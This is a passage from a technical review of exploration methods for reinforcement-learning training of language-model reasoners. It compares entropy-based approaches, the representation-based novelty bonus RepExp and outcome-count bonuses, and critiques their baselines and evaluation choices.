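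The baselines included clip-higher and several other refinements, but at least one baseline looks weak. On MATH-500, GRPO raised the general model's pass@1 only from 54.4% to 55.3%. Zhang and colleagues started from the same base model, also trained on DAPO's data, and reported an increase from 50.9% to 65.6% with DAPO. The reported gain of 8.6 points in pass@16 on MATH-500 may therefore partly reflect a poor baseline run.

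With the changed advantages, token entropy after 2,000 steps was 0.17, compared with 0.34 for the GRPO baseline. The model had become more confident at the uncertain positions and wrote longer answers with more checking. The entropy bonus raised entropy, but on all four benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues tested, the model trained with it solved fewer problems within k attempts (pass@k) than the model trained with the changed advantages.

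This also limits what entropy can predict. According to Wang and colleagues, Cui and others (2025) modelled how performance depends on entropy during training. The relationship may hold within one training recipe, but Cheng and colleagues' results show that it can change with the recipe. Low entropy can warn that a run may soon stop improving, but it does not determine how good the final model will be.

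### Choosing unusual answers to check

A learner can also look for novelty directly, by measuring how much an answer differs from others. Counting repeats is of little use for long answers, which are almost never identical. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead compare the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

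Like DEPO, their method RepExp averages these states over each answer, here in the model's last layer, and compresses the average to 512 numbers. It then subtracts the mean over all answers to the same prompt. Let h be the result. If h₁, h₂, … belong to the answers chosen so far, the novelty of a further answer is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant or 1. For example, suppose h has only two numbers, λ is 1, and the method has already chosen three answers with h = (1, 0). Another answer with h = (1, 0) has a novelty of 0.25, while one with h = (0, 1) has a novelty of 1. SpannerSampling uses the same kind of uncertainty measure, and RepExp is a simplified version of SpannerSampling.

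Tuyls and colleagues first tested the measure without training. For each problem, they sampled a large pool of answers, usually 6,400, and chose which to send to the checker. RepExp starts with a random answer, then repeatedly picks the most novel one left. They compared it with random picks from the same pool, measuring the average number of checks before a correct answer turned up.

With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, RepExp improved checking efficiency by more than 50% on school mathematics, competition mathematics, basic programming and the number puzzle Game of 24. It helped most on hard questions, probably because most wrong answers to a hard problem resemble one another, so the correct answer stands out. With Phi-4, another language model, it was three times as efficient as random choice on the hardest Game of 24 problems.

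The method depends on how well the model represents the text. It did not help, or did harm, with the weakest models, including a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. It also failed when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely tokens more common, so here again more randomness did not improve exploration. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers looked novel.

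This form of RepExp reduces the number of checks but not the amount of computation, so it is useful when checking is expensive. In a preliminary test with protein sequences, it reduced the average number of checks needed to find a plausible sequence from 240 to 6.7. The checks used a structure-prediction program instead of laboratory tests, so the sequences were plausible by that program's scores but were not shown to produce working proteins.

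A second version avoids the pool by adding the novelty measure to the score of each possible next token during generation. On 200 hard competition problems, it solved fewer than ordinary sampling when both had few attempts, but more once they had over roughly 512 to 640. It is slow because it needs at least one extra pass through the model for every token.

### Rewarding unusual answers in training

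During training, Tuyls and colleagues add the novelty measure to the reward in GRPO with a weight of 0.01. They calculate it within each group of eight answers, so an answer counts as novel if it differs from the other seven, even if the model produced many similar answers in earlier rounds.

RepExp gives no bonus when all eight answers are wrong, because giving one reduced performance. Like plain GRPO, it therefore does not directly help with problems on which every sample fails.

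Because its weight is small, the bonus has almost no effect in groups with both right and wrong answers. If half the answers are right, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the bonus changes an advantage by at most 0.02. But when every answer is right, the rewards differ only through the bonus, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation scales those differences up to the normal size of an advantage. The bonus should therefore have its main effect on problems the model already solves, by favouring less typical correct answers. If so, RepExp works mainly by preserving variety, and helps the model solve new problems only through what it learns from the ones it can already solve.

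The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three random seeds. On AIME 2024, the model trained with RepExp solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as the GRPO model did with 256. Across three benchmarks, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's pass@256. Unlike the GRPO model, it matched or exceeded the base model when allowed many attempts. These gains did not extend to single attempts, where RepExp sometimes did slightly worse than the other trained models.

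Tuyls et al. also compared RepExp with the unlikeliness reward of He et al. (2025), which gives correct answers more reward if the current policy assigns them low probability. On AIME 2024, the unlikeliness reward did slightly better than RepExp below 64 attempts and worse above. The original method also included a strong KL penalty and two further changes, which the comparison left out. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the two rewards but does not test RepExp against the best version of the earlier method.

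The GRPO baseline also had neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, so the experiment does not show how much RepExp would add to a recipe that already preserves variety. For AIME 2024, Tuyls and colleagues used the test problems to choose each method's best checkpoint, so the absolute scores there are probably too high. RepExp took about 1.37 times as long per training step as GRPO, although they note that taking the hidden states from the current model would remove the extra time.

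The base model assigns lower likelihood to RepExp's answers than to the GRPO model's, which is presented as evidence that RepExp goes beyond sharpening. Low likelihood is weak evidence of new ability, because nonsense is also unlikely under the base model. RepExp's higher pass@256 is better evidence, although the base model might still solve the same problems with more attempts.

### Counting final answers

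In *Outcome-Based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) measure novelty by the outcome an answer reaches. According to Tuyls and colleagues, the method adapts the bonuses of UCB bandit algorithms to GRPO.

Counting outcomes avoids having to compare long texts. On AIME, for example, the learner can keep a count for each of the thousand possible answers. Tuyls and colleagues point out that the approach suits only tasks with a small set of possible outcomes, which excludes most proofs and programs. It also treats two different solutions as the same if they end in the same number, whereas comparing hidden states might distinguish them.

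In principle, outcome counts could help even when every sampled answer is wrong, because they can steer the model away from numbers the checker has already rejected. On AIME, this would eventually lead to the correct answer. But the model could also earn the bonus by guessing new numbers without improving its reasoning.
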